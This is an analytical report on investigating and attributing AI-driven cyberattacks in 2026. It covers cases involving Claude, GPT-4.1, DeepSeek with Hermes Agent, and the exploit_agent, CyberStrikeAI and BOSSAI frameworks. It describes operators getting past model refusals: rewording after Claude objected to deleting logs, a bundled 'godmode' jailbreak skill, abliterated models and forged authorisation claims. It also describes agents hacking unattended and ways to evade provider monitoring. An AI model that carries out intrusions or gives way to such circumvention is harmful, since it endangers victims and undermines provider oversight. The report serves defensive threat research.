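The September 2026 report describes several operators who returned after a ban or had prepared for one. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it, and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised where the requests came from. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities, and had changed the software to send biology requests to models with more permissive safeguards.

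According to Anthropic, people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used two pools of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's output for training Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second, which they already had ready. On a much smaller scale, a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.

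After Mandiant exposed APT1 in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days. The platform, by contrast, returned within days. The comparison is rough, because people who resell access to Claude are practised at opening accounts and a hacking group may not be. But it suggests that closing an account disrupts an operator far less than exposing APT1's servers and tools did.

An operator can also avoid registering by stealing an API key, a string of characters that lets software use a customer's account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals it suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with one victim's key. Cutting off a stolen key stops the intruder from using it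 but also disrupts its owner's service. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) adds that criminals now harvest such keys in bulk, which makes it harder for a provider to shut them out.

Other operators change models. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train their own model. When its safeguards got in the way, they switched to an older Claude model and a model from another US company, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban only stopped him from developing it further with Claude. Some attackers use open-weight models from the start.

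Shared infrastructure can connect an operator's new accounts to old ones. Anthropic traced one reseller's logins to proxies (servers that relay other people's traffic) that a banned network of accounts had also used. It also linked two clusters of Chinese surveillance accounts through shared infrastructure. Such links can be imprecise because many customers may share one proxy service. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

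Anthropic also watches new accounts for the behaviour of banned operators and can require a suspicious user to verify their identity. Identity checks can be evaded too, and one criminal operator in the report used automation to pass those of cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. Anthropic doesn't publish how often banned operators return, and any count would include only those it recognised.

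### Two models in the Mexican intrusions

According to Check Point Research, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, dividing the work between Claude and an OpenAI model. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the stolen data included documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Among the bodies named as victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

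The operator used Claude Code to help write exploits, map networks and gain higher privileges, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze data from the compromised servers. The operator then used that analysis to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers one part of the campaign, in which the operator compromised a water utility's office network and tried to reach the systems that control its equipment. There, too, Claude did most of the technical work.

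Anthropic's logs would have shown most of the break-ins but not the analysis that helped direct them. OpenAI's logs would have shown requests to summarise server data, which could pass for ordinary IT work, but not the commands used to obtain that data. OpenAI said its tools had refused the operator's attempts to break its rules, but GPT-4.1 still analysed the stolen data, so some of the requests probably did not look like violations.

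Anthropic had a warning in its own records. Early on, Claude objected when the operator asked it to delete logs and hide its command history, pointing out that a legitimate security tester would not need to. The operator then changed approach and got past the refusal, although Claude still refused some later requests.

Criminals can also split work between AI providers to avoid attention. Check Point Research examined EvilTokens, a subscription phishing service, and found that it used open-weight models hosted by the company Groq to write its fraudulent emails. It used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocent to a provider. Check Point concluded that the service was keeping its riskiest work away from the more closely monitored company.

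Providers can make up for some of this by sharing what they find, though one of them has to notice something first. Anthropic discovered a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

In the Mexican case, a firm outside both AI providers uncovered the full operation. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was looking for evidence that hackers had accidentally left in public view when it found long conversations with Claude about breaking into government systems. Researchers recovered records of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands across 34 sessions from the operator's servers. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, and both providers banned the accounts involved.

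Those servers held the combined record because the orchestration layer has to pass results between models, even when they come from different providers. Investigators could read the record only because the operator had left it exposed. Check Point Research found that all the operations in its review came to light through mistakes like this or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences.

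Even this unusually complete record did not identify the person responsible. Claims Journal reported that Gambit had not attributed the intrusions to any group, though its researchers did not believe a foreign government was involved.

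## Intrusions run with DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

In the Mexican case, an exposed server gave researchers the operator's working record but not the operator's identity. A similar mistake exposed another campaign in 2026, which researchers could connect to someone's public accounts. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking operator ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose harness from the AI company Nous Research. The operator also hacked some targets by hand.

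The model chose targets, judged which vulnerabilities were worth trying and wrote code. Hermes Agent gave it a terminal for running commands, a set of skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) and a connection to the messaging app Telegram, through which the operator sent orders.

### A session in May

Unit 42 reconstructed one session from 7 May 2026 and found no instruction from the operator after the initial task. The model first targeted Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit from the code-sharing site GitHub, then used FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, to find 84 installations to try it on. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit also needed settings that this installation did not have.

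The model then looked for a more widely used product. It compared 10 product families by number of installations, searched GitHub for popular new exploits and chose n8n, a program for automating workflows. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The model sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit needed a form that accepted uploads without a login, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 others also failed, and the recovered log ends there.

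Unit 42 classes the successful break-ins as manual. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages remote access, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook.

### How Unit 42 identified the components

Unit 42 could reconstruct the session because the agent had exposed its own files. In response to a Telegram command, Hermes Agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the server could read the operator's exploit scripts, target lists, command history, access keys, configuration files and Hermes session logs.

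The operator had set up four harnesses and at least six models. The configuration files showed which models each harness could use and where it sent its requests, but an investigator with only those files might have thought that every harness and model mattered to the operation. The session logs showed which ones the operator had mainly used. The operator had used the Qwen Code harness in only two sessions and had done little with Claude Code except test connections.

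However, Unit 42 recovered no chats from Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. The operator had used one line in a settings file to limit its storage of responses. Codex also had full access to the folders where the operator developed exploits, which Unit 42 noticed matched the successful attacks. An OpenAI model may therefore have helped with some of the "manual" break-ins. The evidence that DeepSeek supplied the reasoning is strong for the Hermes sessions but weaker for the campaign as a whole.

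Unit 42 identified the model and the harness without relying on traffic at the victims' end. A company running n8n would have seen someone check its software version, which any scanner might do. Researchers have used decoy servers to test whether a victim can recognise a harness from its behaviour alone.

Other researchers have also learned about harnesses from operators' own files. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes three open directories that the security company Hunt.io found on a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hermes Agent was exploring the ministry's network at the time. The operator had switched on the harness's "YOLO" mode, which lets the agent run commands without a person's approval, and the exposed files included the agent's logs, as The Record reported. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026)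 analyses prompt logs that Cisco's research group Talos collected from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex and similar software.

Like the accounts that Anthropic caught, these cases may not be typical of more careful operators.

### From the server to a person

Unit 42 gives two aliases for the operator, knaithe and KnYuan, and places the operator in Zhuhai, China, citing their GitHub activity. On GitHub, the operator maintains 1DayNews, a program that collects reports of new vulnerabilities from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over Telegram. Unit 42 doesn't give a legal name or explain how it connected the exposed server to the GitHub account. As with UglyGorilla in the APT1 case, the public evidence linking the activity to a person came from an account used for other things.

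Model providers could also have identified an account. The operator sent requests from Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, which Unit 42 says was meant to make them harder to trace. But before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes is linked to the campaign.

Requests to DeepSeek went straight to the company's own service, so DeepSeek may hold the best record of the campaign outside the operator's server, along with details of the account that made the requests. A provider's log is of little use to investigators unless the provider shares it. Unit 42 credits OpenAI with confirming the part of the story that involved OpenAI, but mentions no contact with DeepSeek.

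### Replacing the model

This operator used DeepSeek's open-weight models through the company's hosted service. Switching to another open-weight model, such as Qwen or Kimi, would mean sending requests to a different address with a different key.

Hermes Agent makes it easy to switch models. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* documentation, the harness supports several model providers, works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and has a command that opens a menu for choosing a model. The switch itself should take minutes, but the operator might then need some hours of testing, because another model could follow the same skills less reliably or refuse more requests. Unit 42 thinks the operator chose DeepSeek because it had minimal safety controls.

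Almost everything else would stay the same. The skills, the agent's notes, its past sessions and the connection to Telegram are all part of the harness. The operator would keep the same server and scripts. The guide *Hermes Agent (Nous Research)* describes a built-in scheduler for unattended tasks, and any scheduled jobs would continue with the new model. Unit 42 does not mention this operator using it.

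Investigators would mainly lose continuity in the provider's records, since the old provider would see the requests stop and the new one would see an unfamiliar customer. They might not lose even that if the operator buys access through OpenRouter, which sells many models through one account, because a customer there could change models and still leave a continuous record. To avoid providers altogether, an operator would have to run the model privately, which costs far more than switching providers.

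### Replacing the harness

If the operator instead kept DeepSeek but replaced Hermes Agent, the provider account would stay the same and the orchestration layer would change. The new harness would have its own built-in instructions and its own way of passing commands to the terminal.

Nous Research describes Hermes Agent as having a "closed learning loop". The agent stores notes, writes new skills from experience, improves them as it uses them and can search its earlier sessions. This material builds up with use, so a long-time operator has more to transfer when switching to another harness. The operator can copy the files, but the other harness may not be able to use them.

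The skills would probably be the easiest part to move to another harness or model. One of the operator's two custom skills is a written procedure for DeepSeek to search FOFA with a script called fofoapi.py. The script would run under any harness with a terminal, and another model could follow the procedure with little rewriting. The operator also used FofaMap, a free FOFA tool that connects through the Model Context Protocol, so any harness that supports the protocol could use it. The operator would have to set up the Telegram connection and any scheduled jobs again.

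Nous Research says that installing and starting Hermes Agent takes 60 seconds, and a comparable harness should not take much longer. As a rough estimate, someone with this operator's experience might need a day or two to move the skills and notes, reconnect Telegram and check that everything works. A coding agent could shorten this by doing the conversion. The operator already had three other harnesses on the server, though Unit 42 describes the Telegram connection and the custom skills only for Hermes.

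| Trace | After replacing DeepSeek | After replacing Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the model provider | Changes, unless a reseller supplies both models | Stays |
| Custom skills | Stay | Text stays, perhaps in a new format |
| Stored notes and past sessions | Stay | Operator must convert or abandon them |
| Telegram channel | Stays | Account can stay; operator must reconnect it |
| Servers | Stay | Stay |
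| Scheduled tasks | Stay | Operator must set them up again |
| Operator's own scripts and FOFA access | Stay | Stay |
| Wording and pace of commands on the target | May change | May change |
| Estimated effort | Minutes, plus some hours of testing | A day or two |

By these estimates, replacing a harness takes about as long as a new domain takes to become visible across the internet. Bianco ranked tools two levels above domains in how hard they are for attackers to replace, but somebody else has already written a general-purpose harness, and the agent does much of the learning needed to use it.

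An operator who made both changes would still have the same servers, scripts, Telegram account and public GitHub history. Telegram can recognise the account and the cloud host can recognise its customer, but a victim may not see the operator's own IP address. In the campaign against a Malaysian government body, the operator switched to a proxy after the first attempts. The scripts and skills are likely to survive both changes, but Unit 42 could read them only because the agent had published them by accident.

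### Traces across ten campaigns

A victim's records may contain other traces that recur across operations. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, looked for patterns in campaigns that Unit 42 had tracked. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than 10 of these campaigns between July and September 2026, against governments, manufacturers, schools and other organisations. Each began with a web shell, a script planted on a web server that lets an intruder run commands there. A person then set the goal and an agent did most of the work.

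In every campaign, the agents divided their shell commands with headings set between rows of equals signs and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes explaining the reasoning behind each step. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds while a person was typing to 1.4 seconds after an agent took over.

These traces are useful for monitoring because a human intruder rarely works this way. In its account of another case, Unit 42 similarly advises defenders to look for bursts of requests and parallel logins. But a habit found in every campaign gives no information about which of these operators was responsible, and the reasoning notes give less than one bit, since more than half of the campaigns had them.

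The habits would also not be hard to suppress. An operator could instruct the model to leave out headings and comments, or use a script to strip them before the commands reach the target, although some would probably slip through. Slowing the agent down takes time, but often not much. In one of the campaigns, the agent ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days. At the human pace of one command every 23.9 seconds, 8,000 commands would take about 53 hours, so the agent could have kept to that pace and still finished within the 12 days.

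Many of the tools came from public sources. The agents used CopyFail and PwnKit, two exploits for gaining full control of a Linux machine. PwnKit was also among the exploits prepared for the Thai intrusion, according to a summary of the case by the security company Gurucul (2026). Because anyone can download PwnKit, its presence in both cases is weak evidence of a link between the Thai intrusion and one of the others.

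Some traces the agents left were less generic. One agent put web shells in more than 40 places on a Windows server, rotating between five variants. If the operator wrote those variants, or had an agent write them, they might turn up on another victim's server. Agents also reported to orchestration software through web addresses. An address that only one operator uses is a precise indicator while it stays in service.

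Faisal concludes that attribution is getting harder because agents write new attack code for each target, which leaves no stable fingerprint for a group. This is plausible for the code, but it applies less to the servers that agents report to and the accounts through which operators buy model access, because writing new code doesn't replace them.

### How far a popular harness narrows the search

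Knowing that an operator uses Hermes Agent does not narrow the search much. Anyone can install it for free, and within a few months researchers found it in operations with very different aims. The operator in Zhuhai was looking for any vulnerable machine, while the intruders at Thailand's finance ministry were probably spies. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), which is tagged with both DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, describes someone stealing credentials and planning telephone fraud.

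DeepSeek also appears without Hermes. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) is tagged DeepSeek, but the attackers it describes used Cairn, another open-source framework.

Combining several popular components helps attribution less when the same operators tend to use them. In the combination of DeepSeek, Hermes Agent and FOFA, both DeepSeek and FOFA are Chinese services that a Chinese-speaking operator is more likely than others to use, so the bits of identifying information from each cannot simply be added.

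The operator's additions are more specific, provided that the operator really made them. The Zhuhai operator's Hermes installation had three skills for attacking systems. One of them, "godmode", contains instructions for getting models to ignore their safety training, but it comes with Hermes Agent, so its presence doesn't help identify who installed it. The operator had made the other two. A skill that doesn't come with the harness may still be someone else's work. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* points out that anyone can publish skills to public registries and anyone can install them.

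An investigator with a copy of the server could install the same version of Hermes Agent and discard every file that also appears in the fresh installation. They could then search GitHub and the skill registries for the remaining files and discard any that are public. In the Zhuhai case, this would remove godmode and FofaMap and leave the two custom skills and fofoapi.py. The script's name has an "o" where FOFA has an "a", much like the misplaced semicolon in Bianco's example, so it would be a good search term for finding the operator's other servers until the operator renamed the file.

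Hunt.io found a previously unreported implant, Hades, among the files from the Thai intrusion. It may be more useful because an implant has to run on a victim's machine, so other victims can search for it without access to the operator's server. If Hades turned up in another intrusion, it would link the two far more convincingly than Hermes Agent could, at least until it spread to other groups, as APT1's code did.

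Similarities between additions that an agent wrote are weaker evidence of a common author than similarities between handwritten code, because two strangers who ask the same model for a script to search FOFA may get similar scripts. Matching notes from Hermes Agent are stronger evidence, because the notes may record an operator's targets, passwords and failed attempts, and two operators are unlikely to accumulate the same ones.

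## Three systems built to run attacks automatically

The operator in Zhuhai adapted Hermes Agent, a general-purpose harness, for hacking. In October and November 2026, security companies described three systems built specifically to find and exploit weaknesses. Google found exploit_agent, which turns software updates into attacks. TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, found someone using a free tool called CyberStrikeAI against organisations in Japan. The security company Acronis found BOSSAI, which one person used to attack organisations in 11 countries.

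Systems like these tend to have four parts. A planner turns a goal into tasks, and specialist agents carry them out, each with its own instructions and tools. A shared memory stores what the agents learn, so one can continue where another stopped. The operator sets targets and reads results through a control server, which may also send orders to programs the agents have left on victims' machines. The control server belongs to the infrastructure layer as well as the orchestration layer, because it has a network address that outsiders can find.

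### exploit_agent

When a software company repairs a flaw, attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was and target anyone who has not yet installed the update. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each update. When a difference points to a likely flaw, the system drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. Otto (2026) adds in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that exploit_agent chains several agents together and uses both frontier models and models that run locally.

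This design probably needs little planning, because each new update supplies the next task and the steps always come in the same order. Google thinks attackers may find working from updates more efficient than searching for unknown flaws, because the amount of changed code to read is limited.

Google found the system on an exposed staging server, a machine where an operator prepares tools and collects results. The server also held victims' data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script deleted web shells that rival attackers had left. A victim might therefore see a burst of failed logins, then find that a new web shell had appeared and an old one had gone. Google thinks unrestricted autonomous attacks leave a trail noisy enough to make these frameworks easier to detect, at least for now.

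The timing of an attack is less useful. An exploit that arrives soon after an update fits exploit_agent, but many others now work at that speed. Researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of their disclosure, and a campaign that began three days later hit hundreds of organisations. The developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work.

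Google claims a narrower first than some of the headlines suggest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a quarterly report, and the previous edition had found no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Kelli Vanderlee, one of its writers, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain access. In May, the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied had already gone from choosing targets to trying exploits without further instructions, but it did not gain access.

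The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code of an installation on one server. One comment, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter API keys "right here, not in the chat". Information Age reports that the comments suggest a Russian speaker developed the framework, operated it, or both. If somebody wrote it for sale, the developer and the operator could be strangers. Google did not name a group or a state.

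A model may have written the comment. "Not in the chat" sounds like a coding assistant warning its user not to paste secret keys into their conversation. Assistants usually reply in the user's language, so the comment would still point to a Russian speaker, but anyone can ask for comments in Russian. Rid and Buchanan considered language settings weak evidence even when a person had to fake them by hand. Even genuine comments would not narrow the search much, because many possible operators work in Russian.

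The data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A customer may have wanted those targets, or the sites may have been running software the system had an exploit for. The configuration file might be a better lead. If the recovered copy still contained working keys, each model provider could match its own key to an account, although the operator may well have stolen the keys.

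### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a security team looks for weak points in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission, but the software cannot detect whether the owner has given permission.

TrendAI came across CyberStrikeAI while investigating a series of data leaks from Japanese websites. The title of Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) begins "Not only ARTEX", a reference to another automated attack tool that hackers had used in Japan. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), TrendAI found attack tools, target lists, results, logs and command histories in three exposed server environments. One of the three had run CyberStrikeAI for a short period in October.

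The platform divided the work among 44 agents, which covered everything from the first survey of a target to controlling compromised machines, stealing data and writing a report. It could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese.

TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations whose weaknesses the platform had tested, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator had also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The figure of 19 counts organisations tested, not successful intrusions. For each organisation, the platform had written a report in a standard format, with an index of evidence. These files could also serve as memory, allowing a person or another agent to continue the work.

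An organisation on the list may have seen only some probing in its logs, while the attacker's server held a much fuller record that named the organisation.

That record did not show who the operator was or which AI models the operator had used. Investigators who find the orchestration software therefore may not be able to identify the model, although the session logs in the Hermes case showed both. TrendAI found no evidence that the same people were behind the three environments.

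The other two environments belonged to attackers who did more themselves. In one, a person led a 24-day campaign in August and September and used a model for planning and tool development. In the other, AI only helped to write tools and scripts. TrendAI still connected that operator to at least six campaigns between January and October, and described someone experienced, with settled ways of automating work and filing evidence. The exposed server probably made the connection easier, but the operator who relied least on AI left the most recognisable working habits, whereas the tidy reports in the CyberStrikeAI case reflected how the software worked.

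### BOSSAI

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes 12 agents with overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator connected several harnesses and open-source penetration-testing platforms, attached tools through the Model Context Protocol, and ran everything from one environment.

The targets numbered in the hundreds and included banks, universities, military systems, online shops and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency service providers, where the operator stole medical and other personal data.

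Acronis could examine this whole environment, including the operator's requests and the models' replies, which were often refusals. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Openly available Chinese models also refused, and some lectured the operator on cyber law. Several commercial models asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis does not know how they would have responded to a forged engagement letter, the document in which a client authorises a security test. In 2025 the GTG-1002 operator had got past Claude's safety training with a similar claim.

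For the attacks themselves, the operator used "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse. They ran locally, so no provider could log the requests. But they were less effective than the commercial models, and the operator was short of computing power. The agents made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could easily handle.

This is a rare indication of what an operator gives up to leave no trace with a model provider. The operator had to supply hardware and accept lower quality, though both drawbacks should shrink as open-weight models improve. The switch also came too late to hide everything, because the earlier requests had gone to commercial companies. Those that keep logs may still have the refused prompts and the account details. An account that keeps asking for help with exploits and fails to prove permission is worth a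 provider's attention even if the model refuses each time.

Some attackers deal with the hardware shortage by using other people's machines. The operator in TrendAI's 24-day case also targeted AI services to get large amounts of computing capacity cheaply. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China, of breaking into cloud environments and setting up an open-weight model there. The owner of the chips could see that someone was using them, but the customer account would belong to another victim.

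The BOSSAI operator had told the agents not to ask questions, and they made some odd decisions as a result. For instance, they passed over a military base in Honduras because they judged it out of scope. Caltagirone and colleagues treat the choice of victim as a clue to an adversary's motives. Here, an analyst with only a list of victims might have concluded that the operator was avoiding the base, when an agent had misread its instructions.

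Acronis attributes the campaign to a lone operator based in Taiwan, presumably after money, and considers any affiliation unclear. The targets included Taiwan's emergency services, and many people judging by that alone would suspect a foreign government before someone in Taiwan.

### Private and shared code

| | exploit_agent | CyberStrikeAI | BOSSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Several, working in sequence | 44 | 12 |
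| Code | Apparently private | Open source | Operator's own arrangement of partly open-source tools |
| Models | Frontier and local | Unknown | Commercial for building, altered local models for attacking |
| Main evidence | Exposed staging server | Exposed server | Operator's working environment |
| Attribution | Probably a Russian speaker | None | One person based in Taiwan |

Nothing in the published findings of Google's researchers, who named exploit_agent, suggests that strangers can download it. If investigators found its code on a second server, they would therefore have good reason to suspect the same operator or someone close to them. They would lose that reason if the owner sold or leaked the code.

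A second server running CyberStrikeAI would be far weaker evidence of a common operator. Hackers had already used the tool in a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, which The Hacker News covered in March. The Japanese attacks came seven months later, and the shared tool is not evidence that the same people ran both. The reports that CyberStrikeAI writes don't help identify the operator either, since any two users might produce matching ones.

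TrendAI's published findings on the Japanese attacks do not name CyberStrikeAI's publisher. Knowing the publisher would help investigators understand the tool and perhaps ask about its downloads, but it would not show who had used it. For example, 村田 (Murata, 2026), in *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは*, reports that a Chinese-speaking developer released ARTEX for "learning and research". Microsoft and CrowdStrike then reported misuse, attackers linked to the Chinese government were among the users, and someone used it against about 20 Japanese companies. An investigator who assumed the developer was the attacker would have blamed one person for the work of several unrelated groups.

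Other open-source frameworks have spread in the same way. Google saw Cairn in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*), and Unit 42 found it in other attacks. Another attacker customised PentAGI and scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October.

BOSSAI's division of work into 12 roles and its orders to each agent correspond to the Zhuhai operator's custom skills. Few other people would make the same choices, so finding them on two servers would be much better evidence of a link than finding the same public platforms on both.

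### Scanning for control servers

Many of these platforms have a control panel, a web page where the operator enters targets and reads results. If the panel is open to the internet, researchers can find it the same way the Zhuhai operator found vulnerable software. Scanning services such as FOFA connect to large numbers of addresses and record what each one returns. A standard page title, icon or phrase in the reply may identify the software, and searching for that feature lists every server in the service's records that has it.

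The security company NorForge did this kind of work on Cairn. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 exposed panels that were probably used for malicious activity. The panels showed how attackers chose targets, directed agents and kept their access to compromised machines, and some displayed victims' secrets to anyone who opened them. NorForge also found many panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security teams. A scan can therefore identify the software with some confidence but can't establish whether a crime is taking place. To find out, researchers have to read the target list or ask the organisations on it.

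The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) describes a much larger search covering the period since October. According to an AI-generated summary on the newspaper's page, most of the servers hosted tools like ARTEX. If more than half ran ARTEX itself, knowing that an attacker used it would barely help identify the attacker's server. One operator may also run dozens of servers, so the 1,000 servers could belong to far fewer people.

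The same method should find CyberStrikeAI wherever an operator leaves a recognisable panel exposed to the internet. It will miss panels behind a firewall or on a private network, and an operator can move a panel there without rewriting anything. Scan counts therefore include only operators who were careless or did not mind being found.

Such a list is still useful for monitoring. A company can check its logs for connections from the listed addresses, and a cloud host can look up which customer rents a listed server. Only the second check can lead toward a person, through the host's account records.

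### The cost of rewriting a system

An operator who wants to escape a known signature can rename the panel and replace its icon, which should take less than an hour and may be enough to defeat a simple search. A full rewrite would also replace the way the agents divide work, store results and call their tools.

BOSSAI suggests that AI models will do much of the work of building new orchestration. The commercial models refused to attack anyone but would build infrastructure. Software that assigns tasks to agents, saves their notes and shows progress on a web page looks like an ordinary business application, and many honest customers ask for it. A provider that blocked such requests would lose a lot of legitimate business. Safeguards against hacking may therefore do little to make new orchestration harder to build.

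Google described a criminal group whose agents took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole sequence took less than six hours. The group may have had its multi-agent framework ready beforehand, in which case the six hours don't include the time needed to build it. As a rough estimate, a competent operator with a coding agent could probably replace a system like BOSSAI in several days, mostly spent on testing. The errors Acronis recorded suggest that getting 12 agents to cooperate reliably takes longer than writing their code.

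The old system's results are harder to replace. An operator has to either survey every target again or copy the old results into the new system. If the operator copied them and investigators later found both servers, matching target lists or stolen files would connect the servers even if the two programs shared no code.

Changing code also does not hide a group that keeps its other habits. TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampers with widely used software packages, stole credentials in March and April 2026 with SANDCLOCK, a program written mostly in Python for Linux. From April it used DUSTMAKER, which is written in JavaScript and runs on several operating systems. Despite the change of language, Google recognised DUSTMAKER as SANDCLOCK's successor in the same group's operations. Both programs are malware rather than orchestration, and Google does not describe the switch as a response to exposure.

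It is unclear whether exposure led any of the three operators to rebuild. TrendAI, Acronis and Google published their findings between 23 October and 16 November, so the reports could not cover what the operators did next, and little time had passed by early December. The history of the shared tools gives some idea of what to expect. CyberStrikeAI was still in use seven months after the coverage of the FortiGate campaign. ARTEX's author withdrew it, but modified versions have multiplied since, according to 村田. Each modified version may evade signatures written for the original, but if only one operator uses it, it can help investigators recognise that operator better than the original could.

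### The published cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 cases from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that attackers used AI. Reports name the model in 119 (41%) of these cases.

The 289 cases in the database include frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls. AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 cases. The database classes another 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Google's claim of a "first" therefore depends on a stricter definition than the database uses.

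| Year | Cases | Cases in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The database grades cases by the strength of their evidence. It lists 146 as confirmed, which requires a direct statement from an investigator, a government, the victim or the model provider, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts or provider records. Another 110 are "strong", which means a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from what the attackers left behind, such as the style of their code. The remaining 33 are only suspected. For 201 cases, the account comes from a single independent publisher and nobody else has publicly checked it.

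The 119 named models are a biased sample of what attackers use. A provider that catches a customer misusing its models knows which one the customer used, but a victim can rarely tell. The CyberStrikeAI case shows that investigators may not know even when they have the attacker's server. Privately run models are therefore probably underrepresented, and a ranking of models from this database would partly measure which companies look for misuse and publish what they find.

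The database omits attacks that nobody wrote up, as its compilers point out, and attacks that victims reported without realising an agent had carried them out. The rise from 80 cases to 177 could come from more attacks, more companies looking for AI, or more interest in publishing, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed. Exposed servers are probably overrepresented, since an operator who closes the server and runs a private model may never appear in the count.

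## One model imitating five state hacking groups

Investigators who have neither the operator's server nor a provider's log must work from what the agents did on the victim's machines. Bianco considered techniques the hardest part of this evidence for human intruders to change. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could adopt a particular group's techniques on request. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a hacking group that pursues chosen targets over a long period, usually for a state.

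The experiment shows that an agent can reproduce many techniques from a group's published profile, but not that an investigator would mistake the agent for the group. This evidence falls short of the "collapse" of attribution by technique in the paper's subtitle.

### Five personas and two networks

The attacker in every run was Claude Opus 4.6, in a harness from Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company where most of the researchers work. In each run it took on one of five personas. APT28 and APT44 are units of Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors blame APT44 for Olympic Destroyer. APT29, also called Midnight Blizzard, belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The other two are APT41, a Chinese group that both spies and steals money, and North Korea's Lazarus.

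The agent's instructions consisted of a shared prompt on how to run an intrusion, a persona a few pages long, and a short message with the entry point and the goal. The researchers wrote each persona from the group's public page in ATT&CK. It described the group's aims and habits and gave example commands for its favourite techniques. On a given network, only the persona changed from one group to the next.

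CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armies and governments, supplied two simulated networks. The enterprise network had about 20 machines, with default passwords on its firewalls and security tools. The military network had about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency. Its gateways kept an intruder in one part of the network from reaching the others.

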